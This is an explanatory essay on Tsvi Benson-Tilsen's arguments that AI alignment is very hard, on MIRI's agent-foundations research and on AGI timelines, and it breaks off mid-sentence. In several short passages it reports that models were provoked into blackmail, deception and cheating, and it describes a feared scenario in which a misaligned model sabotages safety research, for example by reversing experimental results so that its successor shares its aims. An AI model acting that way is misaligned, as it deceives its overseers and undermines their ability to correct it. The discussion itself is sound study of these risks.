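# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen on why AI alignment is very hard and why he turned to human intelligence amplification

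## Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and the outline of his argument

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen is a mathematician who worked for about seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, on the theory of how to make superhuman artificial intelligence (AI) safe. He then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes technology that would let parents choose or change the genomes of their future children. He says both jobs serve the same aim. He thinks the safety problem is probably too hard for the people now alive, and that the best remaining plan is to delay dangerous AI while a more capable generation grows up.

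According to MIRI's *Our Team* page, Benson-Tilsen holds a mathematics degree from the University of Chicago, went on leave from a PhD programme in logic at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined the institute in June 2017. He had already worked with its researchers on *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper on how to assign degrees of belief to mathematical statements. He says he spent about a decade on what he calls the hard problem, which is longer than his employment at MIRI and presumably includes that earlier work. Mother Jones (2026) reports that after seven years at MIRI he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve the problem, and that he now doubts anybody is.

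The magazine dates the founding of the Berkeley Genomics Project to late 2024, but Benson-Tilsen's change of work was more gradual. In a 2025 funding appeal on Manifund, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, he writes that he had already spent three years studying the field. His co-founder, Rachel Reid, concentrates on events, including a summit in June 2025 that drew over a hundred scientists, entrepreneurs and parents. His largest piece of work since leaving MIRI is a survey of the technical routes, *Methods for strong human germline engineering* (TsviBT, 2025), which he half-apologetically calls a book. He posts as TsviBT on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, and keeps a blog of longer and more difficult essays.

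### AGI, alignment and amplification

Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its future in some comparable way. Benson-Tilsen is concerned with the existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he uses in a demanding sense. Writing as TsviBT (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he defined AGI by how it affects the world. Humanity developed methods for figuring things out, used them to learn a great deal, and built powerful artefacts from what it learned. An AGI would have very large effects in the same way. A narrow program that only searched arrangements of atoms and found a way to manufacture things atom by atom might be just as deadly, but it would not be an AGI. He also doesn't count current language models, which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to follow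 instructions and solve tasks, because he thinks they do not form and rework concepts as people do.

Alignment is the task of designing an AGI so that it does what humans would want. Benson-Tilsen limits the technical problem to minds and their design, which excludes governance, recruitment and fundraising, even if they are useful. Most people in the field use the word more loosely. Staff at AI companies, for example, also call it alignment when they train a chatbot to be honest or study why it cheats on tests. Benson-Tilsen thinks some of that research is good and helps make risks visible, but that it barely makes sense to call it alignment.

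Human intelligence amplification (HIA) covers any technology that makes people substantially better at solving hard problems. Benson-Tilsen wants a strong version, and his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives the goal as creating many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above average. On a normal curve that is about one person in a trillion, so probably nobody at that level has ever lived. The abilities he would like to increase include creativity, wisdom, judgement and philosophical ability, as well as speed and memory. He favours reprogenetics, his word for engineering the human germline, meaning the eggs, sperm and embryos whose genomes pass on to later generations.

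### What MIRI set out to do

MIRI's technical programme began from a worry that testing, however extensive, would not justify enough confidence in a smarter-than-human system. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued this in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, where they called such a system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. One of their examples is an evolutionary search program whose task was to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, which no one had thought to rule out. Surprises of this sort could be catastrophic with a system cleverer than its designers, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of what problem the system is supposed to solve and why it should keep solving it in situations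 nobody foresaw.

MIRI took chess as its model for such an account. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon's 1950 paper described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible continuations and works backwards from the ends. No computer can search the whole tree, but the paper gave programmers the concepts to understand why their shortcuts worked. MIRI wanted the equivalent for general intelligence. Agent foundations is research of that kind, mathematical and conceptual work on what agents, beliefs, goals and decisions are, meant as groundwork for alignment.

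*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a later MIRI survey, uses two characters to show why the older theory of rational choice is inadequate. Alexei is playing a video game. He sits outside the game, interacts with it only through a controller, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself. The older theory describes him well. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on. She is too small to store a full model of it, her own choice is one of the facts about it, and she is made of parts that she or others might alter. Any machine operating in the real world is in Emmy's position.

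One example is how she should reason about logic. Standard probability theory assumes that someone who knows the rules of a system also knows everything that follows from them. Soares and Fallenstein counter with the example of a box containing an extremely complicated contraption that drops a ball out of one of two chutes. A reasoner may know every gear in the box and still not know where the ball will come out, because working it out would take too long. This is called logical uncertainty, and it is the subject of the 2016 paper.

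Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain their answer through a stock market. Every mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 50 percent must be willing to buy or sell the share at 50 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, very roughly, no trader with limited tolerance for risk and an efficiently computable strategy can make unbounded profits from it over time. If every statement in some endless series is true and the reasoner keeps pricing each at 30 cents, a trader who has spotted the pattern can make unbounded profits by buying every time. So a reasoner that meets the criterion has to learn the pattern, often long before it has the resources to check the statements one by one. Garrabrant and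 colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion and show that it also comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, where paradoxes of self-reference usually arise.

Self-reference causes worse trouble when the agent has to act. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. Suppose it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will not take the ten. To compare its options it must still ask what would happen if it did. Write A for taking the ten and B for some outcome, and the textbook formula gives

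P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A) = 0/0,

which has no value. An agent that relies on proofs fares no better. Let it search for a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0", with instructions to take the five if it finds one and the ten otherwise. If there were such a proof, the agent would find it and take the five, which does pay $5. "I take the ten" would then be false, and in logic a false statement implies anything, so the whole sentence would be true. The agent can follow this reasoning too. Löb's theorem does the rest: if a system can prove that a proof of some sentence P would make P true, then it can prove P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable",

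□(□P → P) → □P.

Given enough time to search, then, the agent finds its proof and takes the smaller bill. The agent lacks a sound way to work out what would follow if a fixed program did something it does not do. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual, and MIRI lists logical counterfactuals among Benson-Tilsen's research topics, along with logical uncertainty and reflectively stable decision making.

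A related obstacle appears when an agent improves itself or builds a successor. The agent cannot check in advance everything the smarter system will do, because if it could foresee every move, the system would not be smarter. It could try to reason instead that the successor thinks as it does, that its own thinking is sound, and that the successor is therefore sound too. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this inference leads to inconsistency, by results going back to Gödel.

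Another puzzle is that an agent's picture of the world changes as it learns. An agent might have the goal of making diamond, defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If it later adopts a quantum physics in which nothing clearly corresponds to the old word "atom", it needs some way to work out what its goal was about. This puzzle is the closest of these to Benson-Tilsen's later writing. In *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty*, he discusses a mind whose new ideas keep invalidating what its makers had predicted or specified about its effects.

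### The argument in five steps

His posts, interviews and project pages together yield four premises and a conclusion.

1. Aligning a superhuman mind is extremely hard, probably harder than anything humanity has ever done. The field is also pre-paradigm: it has no agreed problems, concepts or methods, and no one is close to knowing how to look for a solution.
2. The theory that exists, agent foundations included, is worth pursuing but grows too slowly to be counted on.
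3. Success with language models, whether in making them capable or in making them behave, is little evidence about AGI, which may be decades away.
4. Substantially smarter people would have a better chance of solving alignment.
5. So stopping AGI research should come first, amplifying human intelligence second, and technical alignment research third.

Most of the ranking comes from *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, a guide he wrote for people entering the field. He tells them he doesn't especially think they should try to solve alignment, because he thinks stopping research that makes AI more capable matters more, and alignment is so hard that human intelligence amplification is the better investment.

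He is less explicit about the order of the first two items, and that order rests mostly on how one depends on the other. The appeal on Manifund describes delaying AGI, at least until humans can solve alignment, as the only hope, and smarter people as the means of solving it. In Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), a podcast interview, he argued that society should stop AGI development and stigmatise it as it does gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities. But the gap between first and second place is small. In 2023 he reckoned that if enhanced humans could solve alignment and ordinary ones could not in time, getting enhanced humans a year sooner would be almost as valuable as getting AGI a year later. He also gives substantial probability to a future in which no slowdown succeeds but AGI turns out to be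 hard to make, and the genomic work would still be useful in that case.

The argument depends on premise 3 more than its position suggests, because children take about two decades to grow up and the technology that would make them unusually able does not yet exist. Someone who accepts premises 1, 2 and 4 but expects AGI within five years could conclude that stopping it is the only item on the list worth any effort. Benson-Tilsen recognizes this. He wrote in 2023 that everyone would die if AGI came in five years, but his median date for AGI at the time was around 2075.

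Benson-Tilsen labels much of his argument as opinion. He describes his advice to researchers as "quickly-written, better-than-nothing" and says he wrote it in a day. He warns that the advice is not consensus and that he states it confidently without evidence or justification, and he refers readers to the comments for critiques. In those comments he calls his view that some still unknown approach has a better chance than agent foundations "basically just a guess about methodology about theory". His blog gives more of the reasoning, though he introduces one post there, *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023), as closer to research notes than to exposition. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he says that he had always taken the value of greater brainpower for granted, asks for counterarguments, and acknowledges that he might talk himself out of working on intelligence amplification.

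## Why he thinks alignment is very hard, and how he judges agent foundations

### Minds are large and partly alien

Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment is exceptionally hard mainly because of the size of minds. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he describes them as big, complex and interdependent, with many subtle aspects that people do not yet know how to think about. He warns that a newcomer who keeps to "nice, empirical, mathematical things" is searching under the streetlight because that is where the light is. He thinks ordinary science is great but too slow for alignment.

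His dialogue *Koan divining alien datastructures from RAM activations* illustrates the point with a puzzle. An explorer finds a working computer in the ruins of an alien civilisation and can watch its memory cells switch on and off. Suppose the program uses a hash table, which calculates where to store each entry from the entry's name, so that the computer can later go straight to it. An expert might recognise the pattern. Someone who has never heard of hash tables will see a mess, because the table looks different with different data, occupies different parts of memory on different runs, and may rearrange its entries each time the program starts.

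One character, Blue, suggests looking for correlations between memory cells and working out which cause which. The other, Red, replies that this suits an investigator like Michael Faraday, who could handle magnets and currents until he knew their behaviour thoroughly, but that the memory cells give only a garbled view of the idea behind them. Red adds that someone could simulate a calculator's physics well enough to predict everything it does and still not understand addition.

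Red advises working with computers, because people invent such structures while trying to make computers do difficult things. For minds, the equivalent is to study thinking, starting with one's own. That step is contentious because introspection often misleads people about why they do what they do. Red also accepts that neuroscience is worthwhile if the researcher keeps the right question in mind, and praises Steven Byrnes, who approaches AGI safety through the algorithms of the brain. Neither point refutes the narrower claim that complete access to a mechanism does not supply the concepts needed to understand it.

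### What are values?

In the comments on his advice to researchers, Benson-Tilsen says the field has basically not addressed questions as central as "what are values". He thinks the people who discuss them mostly investigate the wrong question, and that nobody has made a serious or large-scale attempt to address them.

*The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* starts by roughly defining an agent's values as the direction in which it pushes the world. He finds this definition inadequate. A smoker who wants to quit but buys cigarettes every morning pushes the world in two directions, and the definition doesn't specify which one is the value. An observer could also watch an AGI for a long time without learning whether it wanted people to flourish or wanted to fill the galaxy with diamonds, because with either goal it would begin by acquiring knowledge, money and computers.

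Many optimists would answer that nobody has to define human values. They would build an AGI that follows instructions and accepts correction, which is a much simpler target and leaves room to fix mistakes. This weakens the complaint about values. But Benson-Tilsen also says in his essay that a growing mind has to stay correctable while its parts change, and that it may be hard to tell from the outside whether a mind really serves humans or does so only while it is convenient. The optimists still need to know what would keep an AGI willing to accept correction.

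Another argument that alignment is hard would apply even to a mind that never changed. Alice wants food in her own stomach. A machine that serves her should want food in Alice's stomach, not its own, so it has to convert her goal into its own point of view and its own concepts, much as relativity converts positions and speeds between observers. Nobody has worked out the rules for this conversion.

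### Why new ideas might change a mind's aims

*The voyage of novelty* defines novelty as understanding that is new to a mind and does not easily translate into anything the mind already has. People want AGI because they want understanding they do not have, so a design that avoided novelty would not give them what they want.

The essay on aligned novelty compares such a mind to a ship that sailors rebuild at sea, an image from the philosopher Otto Neurath. It is hard to follow what such a mind is thinking. An outsider who overhears set theorists discussing the "proper forcing axiom" can tell that they are reasoning, but cannot check the reasoning or see what follows from it. A less obvious difficulty is that a part of the mind can stay the same while its effect changes, as a piece of code behaves differently when someone changes a function it calls. For example, an agent may keep its goal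 but adopt a new decision theory (a rule for choosing between actions) and then act so differently that an observer who had correctly identified the goal would still be wrong about the behaviour.

Benson-Tilsen also gives the example of a plumber, who he knows can fix a shutoff valve and can't soundproof a room. He has no idea how the plumber does the work, and usually he doesn't need to know. But a mind that keeps learning combines old skills with new ones, so a list of what it can do goes out of date, and someone who never understood how the skills worked gets no warning.

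TsviBT gives the most condensed version of the argument in *TsviBT's Shortform*. A highly capable mind, he argues, has a source of knowledge, and that source involves deep change. Deep change means that many strong pursuits of goals act on every part of the mind. Under that pressure, nothing stays the same unless it has to, including architectures, constraints and ways of dividing up the world. Anyone who wants the property "this machine doesn't kill all humans" to last must therefore know what sort of thing can last. He thinks the field never understood this, and mistook the study of reflective stability (which properties a mind keeps when it can examine and change itself) for a study of guarantees or ideal rationality.

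The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing stays put unless it has to. One objection is that an agent with a goal has a reason to keep it, since a later self that had dropped the goal would do less to achieve it. Benson-Tilsen can accept this, because he says that some elements do persist. But the objection applies only to a mind that already has a settled aim and can protect it. He is worried about an earlier stage, when values and understanding may not yet be separate and it is still open which motives will prevail. This supports the conclusion that builders do not know what will last, though it does not show that a benevolent aim would be lost. The evidence from humans is mixed, since most people still love their parents after decades of learning, but many abandon the religion they grew up in.

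Researchers also disagree about whether anyone needs to solve this. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) note that problems of reflective stability are not obviously present in current language models, so it is unclear whether they prevent people from safely handing intellectual work to AI. They propose that the problems could appear later if a model steps back from a task because its priorities would now be different, and its preferences turn out to be unstable. They developed preliminary evaluations of both tendencies, so at least part of the dispute can be tested.

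### Only one try

Engineers would ordinarily handle much of this by building something, watching it fail and repairing it. *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that this won't work for AGI because a failed first attempt kills everyone. It also argues that good outcomes are narrow targets. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but surgery requires knowing where and how to cut, and what to do afterwards. Similarly, making a pile of nuclear material melt down is much easier than drawing usable energy from it.

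This gives reckless builders an advantage. They only want to make a powerful machine, so they can keep trying, because their failures are harmless and each one teaches them something. Anyone who needs the machine to be safe has to understand it in advance, because they can't learn from failing at the attempt that matters.

The premise that there is only one try can be disputed, because developers might use weaker AIs to help align slightly stronger ones and solve problems as they arise. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* discusses that plan, though its author is not confident enough in it "to sleep soundly at night". The plan works if people survive each generation's failures and those failures resemble the next generation's. Benson-Tilsen expects new ideas to reorganise how the AI's mind works at some point. If they do, the earlier tests will provide little evidence about the system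 that can do irreparable harm.

### Builder and breaker

He advises people trying to make progress without experiments to play a game called builder/breaker. One side proposes a complete design for a useful and safe AGI, and the other finds the fundamental reason it cannot work. One person can play both sides. He tells beginners to do this five or ten times as much as they otherwise would.

In a short round, the builder might propose an AGI that only answers questions and is trained on the ratings of human judges. The breaker objects that ratings measure what the judges find convincing, so on questions beyond their understanding a persuasive falsehood can score as well as the truth. The builder adds a second AGI to criticise the first one's answers. The breaker asks why the critic would be honest, given that the same judges train it. The problem of ensuring honesty has moved from the first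 AGI to the second. Benson-Tilsen recommends working on full designs because people who work only on components do not learn to notice when a problem has been moved instead of solved.

He then wants the player to generalise boldly from this failure, perhaps concluding that no design can work if it depends on people judging results they do not understand. Next the player challenges that conclusion. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so people can trust the theorem without knowing anything about the mind that found it. The essay on novelty makes a similar exception for searches with a unique, verifiable answer. The conclusion then applies only to tasks without such a check, such as deciding how a society should use a new technology.

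A researcher who demands a complete plan may never start. Vaintrob, in *Dmitry Vaintrob's Shortform*, argues that work can be worth doing before anyone has a "complete story for how they save the world". He accepts that safety research can be too abstract, but compares it to a logic game, where there is a large range between planning the whole game before the first move and moving at random. This objection is weak against builder/breaker as training for beginners, but stronger when Benson-Tilsen judges whole fields by whether they are on the way to a solution.

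### The moon from ancient Greece

He made that judgement in November 2025, in the comments on his advice, with what he called a "tacky analogy" in which the task is to get to the moon starting with ancient Greek technology.

- Most current alignment research would be like making nicer sketches of the moon with the naked eye.
- Some interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, would be like learning to grind stone. That might lead to telescopes and a closer look at the moon, which is still irrelevant, and much later to other lenses that would help a little.
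- Work on "cheese vectors" would be like mixing substances at random. The name comes from experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity of a maze-solving network so that it ignored the cheese. Random mixing won't reach the moon, but it could turn up reactive substances, then explosives and finally rocket propellant.
- Most agent foundations would be like "mathematicians screwing around". It is healthy and interesting, and it builds towards calculus, which a moon mission needs for trajectories and propellant, but it takes a very long time.
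- The last item is something unknown to him and, as far as he is aware, to everyone else. It would somehow let people solve alignment within 50 years, or reach the moon within 100.

The analogy is more favorable to agent foundations than it first sounds. Greek geometers studied the ellipse about eighteen centuries before Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and nobody could plan a moon flight without that knowledge. The geometers also could not tell which of their curves would matter.

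But starting the analogy in ancient Greece assumes most of what is in dispute. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, another online post, also compares alignment to the moon landings, but starts from the development of the rocket equation. A rough estimate that its author obtained from a language model puts the early pioneers' work, from 1903 to 1945, at about 250 to 350 person-years, and the German V-2 programme at 3,000 to 5,250. In the discussion of the post, its author suggests that alignment may be 10 percent done, mostly through progress in the last five years or so. Benson-Tilsen would count little of that progress. The two disagree more about whether alignment has anything like a rocket equation yet than about the amount of work.

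He thinks the field does not even have a proper list of problems. He advises newcomers to read some of the less mathematical writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, but not much more. He says the field solved neither its problems nor its "meta problems", which are stating problems well, stating the important ones, choosing between them, noticing when an important problem has gone unstated, and correcting such failures in public discussion. This criticism is too sweeping, because he helped to state at least one problem well himself.

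### What logical induction secures

The 2016 paper on logical induction, which Benson-Tilsen wrote with Scott Garrabrant, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, turned the vague problem of logical uncertainty into an exact one. In its market for mathematical statements the reasoner sets prices day after day, while a slow prover adds to a list of theorems. A world W is plausible on day n if it assigns true or false to every statement without contradicting the list so far. Write V(n, W) for what a trader's holdings are worth on day n in world W, after subtracting what they cost. The trader exploits the market if, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days,

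V(n, W) never falls below some fixed amount, but has no upper limit.

No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

Imagine that statements of the form "this digit of π is a 7" stay priced at 5 cents, for digits much too far out to compute on the day of the bet. A trader buys 100 shares, each in a different statement, for $5. If the digits behave like random ones, as they appear to, about ten of the shares eventually pay $1 each, roughly doubling the trader's money. By waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones, the trader keeps possible losses within a fixed budget while profits grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore move its price for such statements towards 10 cents, unless some quickly computable pattern reveals more about the digits.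 Each statement's own price goes to $1 or zero over time, as the prover reaches it.

This is a real achievement, but it has clear limits. The criterion concerns only the long run. If the prices of the first million days were replaced with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor, so the definition guarantees nothing about beliefs on a particular day. The language of the statements is also fixed from the start, whereas Benson-Tilsen worries about ideas that do not translate into a mind's existing language. The prices don't include any goals, so a doctor and a poisoner could use the same logical inductor. Nor does a logical inductor by itself provide a way to reason about actions that an agent is certain not to take.

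In his essay on novelty, written seven years later, he describes the limits of guarantees of this sort. Nobody can foresee Garry Kasparov's next chess move, but it is safe to bet that he will win. Similarly, an observer who cannot predict whether a growing mind will come to believe some statement P may still be confident that its probabilities for P and for not-P will add up to about 1. That constrains the mind's behaviour a little, but the regularity depends on many other parts of the mind and may disappear when they change.

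Benson-Tilsen judges the body of work as a whole. In his short post on reflective stability, he calls the older research led by Yudkowsky on decision theory, self-trusting agents and probability relevant, but also refers to its failure. He adds that people cannot respond by trying something else, because the basic problem is still there. He does not assess logical induction by name in that post or in the moon analogy. By the analogy's standard, logical induction would be sound early mathematics, useful in any eventual theory of minds but far from a theory of what they pursue.

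### Too slow, or hardly tried?

A commenter on his advice suggested that he debate someone more hopeful about agent foundations, such as John Wentworth, Abram Demski or Sam Eisenstat. Benson-Tilsen was willing but wasn't sure they disagreed with him. He guessed that many of them would call their research a natural next step that could take a really long time. Others might say it was on the main path and could work in "a small number of decades".

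If AGI comes as late as his median date, a theory that matured within a few decades would be ready before it. His low ranking of this research therefore depends on the hopeful theorists being wrong about the pace. He has no calculation to show that they are wrong, only what he admits is a guess about method.

Others share his low estimate for nearly the opposite reason. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses strong doubt that abstract work on decision theory will help. One reason it gives, in a passage about another mathematical programme, is that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, hacks and intuition. Benson-Tilsen wants more theory about minds, of a kind that does not exist yet, and would not expect experiments on today's networks to replace it.

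Cryptography gives theorists some encouragement. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a new nonprofit whose founders want to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for secret communication, by turning vague concepts into precise definitions and then inventing mechanisms that meet them. Modern cryptographers call a cipher secure if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than guessing, a definition similar in form to the one for logical inductors. RESI's founders also expect impossibility results to show where a problem needs restating, which would partly fix the "meta problems". But cryptographers knew roughly what they wanted, which was for an eavesdropper to learn nothing, and Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody can yet state an equivalent goal for a mind's values.

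His complaints about the field also weaken the case for his pessimism. He calls the important part of alignment "very very neglected" and says that its central questions have received little serious work. If so, the lack of progress is weak evidence that the problem is hard, because few people have tried to solve it. His better evidence is the argument about minds that keep changing, which doesn't depend on how much progress researchers have made. Neglect also raises the likely value of adding people. Benson-Tilsen has proposed paying newcomers to spend one to four years investigating alignment from scratch, even if the money has to come out of existing research. That would test how much of the difficulty comes from neglect.

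## What language models show about alignment and about how soon AGI comes

Benson-Tilsen thinks many researchers read too much into language models when they conclude that alignment has already become easier because current AI systems mostly behave well, or that AGI will come soon because those systems keep improving. His reason in both cases is that the models lack the kind of understanding that forms new concepts from little data.

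### Fixed, partial concepts

In 2023 TsviBT described a language model's concepts as fixed and partial. The model can combine them and draw conclusions from them, much as a person does. But it does not rework them to fit a new context, so it will fail to follow some analogies that people follow easily. More training adds more partial concepts but requires a lot of data. He did not expect this to change even if developers kept training the model indefinitely by similar methods.

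He blames much of the confusion on a "broken inference". If a person says certain things about category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, a listener can infer that the person has a feel for the objects involved. The person could recognise the same structure somewhere new, or drop one of its properties and say what would still be true. The same sentences from a language model do not support that inference, because developers optimise models for short tasks with clear scores and plenty of examples. People rightly concluded from the models' performance that they were surprisingly intelligent, but he thinks people should also have concluded that the performance takes less general intelligence than they had supposed. He later made the same point with search engines, which can bring up a superb poem from a few keystrokes. Someone would mistake this for machine creativity only if they forgot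 that a human wrote the poem.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, his 2025 written dialogue with Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes copying an idea from originating it. A child who works out what chairs are largely alone, and then learns that other people call them "chairs", has originated the idea even though other people already had it. Benson-Tilsen thinks language models mostly skip that work and take the results from human text. They also can't easily learn how to do the work from the text, because mathematicians, for example, publish finished proofs and leave out the false starts and discarded combinations that led to them.

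Demski countered with an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the model could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a name to mental elements it already had. The experiment does show that models can infer unstated facts, but a short computer function is made of parts that appear countless times in any language model's training data. Demski also worried that "creativity" would come to mean whatever AI could not yet do. But Benson-Tilsen does grant trained models "a tiny but nonzero amount" of fluid intelligence, the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems.

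### What good behaviour is evidence of

If he is right about current models' concepts, these models never go through the change he fears most, in which new understanding reorganises a mind and alters what its old goals lead it to do. A company could then make such a model perfectly honest without learning how to keep an AGI honest. He therefore refuses to call most work on current models alignment research, though he hopes that people who see models deceive or cheat will be more willing to slow AGI down.

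Optimists about alignment have a good case. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment made no further progress. In 2019 leading researchers were debating whether AI could learn human values, because the most impressive systems learned by trial and error in simulated games. Language models learn a great deal about human values from human writing, so developers can write down principles such as "be helpful" and expect the model to understand them.

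Garriga-Alonso adds that progress has been smooth, which lets developers fail many times and learn from each failure. His plan works like a proof by induction, with each aligned model helping to align its successor. The successor is less capable than its predecessor for most of its training, so developers can instil good values early and preserve them. The plan does not require anyone to align a vastly superhuman mind in one step.

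Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, takes a position between the two. He thinks current models are quite well aligned and that the plan has a reasonable chance. But he expects the problem to become substantially harder once models are smarter than the people overseeing them, and he says Anthropic still relies heavily on human review. He worries most about sabotage of safety research. If people were using a misaligned model to design its successor, the model would not have to seize power itself. It could align the successor to its own aims, perhaps simply by reversing the sign of some experimental results. He puts the probability of each route to catastrophe he describes below one half.

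Hubinger also argues that the gap in ability between one model and the next is growing, which would make each step of the induction harder than the last. A researcher who helped develop the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, objected that whether the gap is growing depends on how ability is measured. The length of software tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but the index had risen roughly in a straight line at the time of the objection. Neither measure directly shows how hard it is for one model to supervise the next.

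Experience so far gives some support to each side. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for using weaker AI to help oversee stronger AI had worked better than he expected. But researchers who tried to provoke bad behaviour have got models to blackmail, deceive and cheat. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says the field is still working "on easy mode", because current models are not really superhuman.

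The blackmail and cheating are a problem for the induction plan, which needs good values to hold up in situations that the training did not cover. But researchers provoked this behaviour deliberately, so it shows what can go wrong more than how often it does. It also doesn't help Benson-Tilsen much, because if successes with language models are weak evidence about AGI, the failures are too. His pessimism still has to rest on his argument about minds that change. The optimists can also reply that systems descended from language models may transform the world without ever becoming AGI in his sense, in which case the behaviour of those systems is what matters.

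### How soon he expects AGI

In a 2023 forecast that he called "butt-numbers", Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3–10 percent chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45 percent chance in the 45 or so years after that. His median was about 2075, with a long tail because civilisation might collapse or AGI might be extremely hard to make. He later put the chance by 2045 at roughly 20 percent, which is about the upper end of what the earlier figures imply if the 40–45 percent is spread evenly over its period. When asked whether his timelines were still that long, he said his views had changed little and his median was definitely later than 2035. All these figures assume that nobody imposes a pause.

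Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, which a computer does not contain by default, just as a pile of steel is not a bridge. There is no strong evidence that people have found all or most of these ideas. Forecasters should therefore be quite uncertain and spread their probability for AGI's arrival over many decades. Demski objected that the same reasoning would make a bridge seem far off even while engineers were building it. Benson-Tilsen answered that the engineers make a bridge much more likely, but anyone who predicts that they will finish within a few years must know something about how much is left to do.

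A common case for short timelines, which Benson-Tilsen takes from the researcher Carl Shulman, is that companies have been increasing computing power about four times as fast as in most of AI's history. If some unknown amount of computing is enough for AGI, they are moving through the range of possible amounts unusually quickly. Benson-Tilsen accepts this logic only if every necessary input is growing, and he thinks one of them, the number of original thinkers about intelligence, has grown much less.

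Demski began the dialogue by putting the chance of superintelligence by about 2030 at 50 or 60 percent. He pointed out that AI companies had already changed their methods twice when the existing ones were no longer enough, first to training models on human ratings and then to training them on problems whose answers a computer can check. With the second method, models can surpass the people whose writing they learned from. He compared progress to water rising against a dam. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water came from another dam upstream, the stock of human text, and that this dam was already fully open. Demski thought the flood might burst a second dam, because models that had absorbed all the published research could combine ideas nobody had yet tried together.

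Much of their disagreement is about how far AI can speed up the search for new ideas. In a comment elsewhere, Benson-Tilsen illustrated his doubts with a program that spends half its time on task A and a quarter each on B and C. If a programmer cuts A to 1 percent of the original total, the program runs

1 / (0.01 + 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 1.96

times as fast. Cutting A to 0.1 percent raises this only to about 2.00. If AI takes over the coding and leaves the deep ideas to people, research on AGI will soon stop accelerating. He doubts that it would go much more than twice as fast, because ideas of this kind come to most researchers never and to a genius perhaps several times. Demski thinks implementation is a larger share of the work. A professor's vision may take generations of graduate students 30 years to build, and if AI reduces that to weeks, researchers can try every neglected idea and learn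 from the results.

By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30 percent. He gave scaling alone less than a 10 percent chance of success by 2030, so most of his estimate depended on new methods. Benson-Tilsen saw a less than 4 percent chance that the work of companies like OpenAI would lead to AGI by then, and in the comments he gave his own figure as about 0.5 or 1 percent. He thinks even a 0.1 percent chance is reason enough to ban the work immediately.

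### The tests he set

Benson-Tilsen dislikes requests for precise predictions, because tasks that are easy to score tend to be short and similar to one another, and developers train models on just such tasks. He nevertheless listed three things that language models probably would not do in the next few years:

- come up on their own with many mathematical concepts as interesting and relevant as those of human mathematicians;
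- do insightful science on their own;
- perform as well as the language models of the time with 300 times less training data.

He later thought 1,000 or 3,000 times less would have been closer to what he meant. His real threshold was ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by age 40. If that person has read 2,000 books of 100,000 words each, the threshold is 2 billion words, while large models train on trillions. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers matched GPT-2, a 2019 model, using roughly as much language as a human learns from. Demski thought larger budgets would take the method much further. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because the system was so much worse than current ones. He calls data efficiency a side issue and says success at it would shorten his timelines only somewhat.

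His angular momentum experiment tests concept formation more directly. Researchers would remove every mention of angular momentum from a model's training data but leave in ordinary momentum, rotation and the rest of mathematics. They would then give the model examples and time to think. He would be impressed if it could answer questions about angular momentum correctly, because it would have had to acquire a concept that was new to it. A commenter later predicted that a reasoning model would notice that the quantity

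**L** = **r** × **p**

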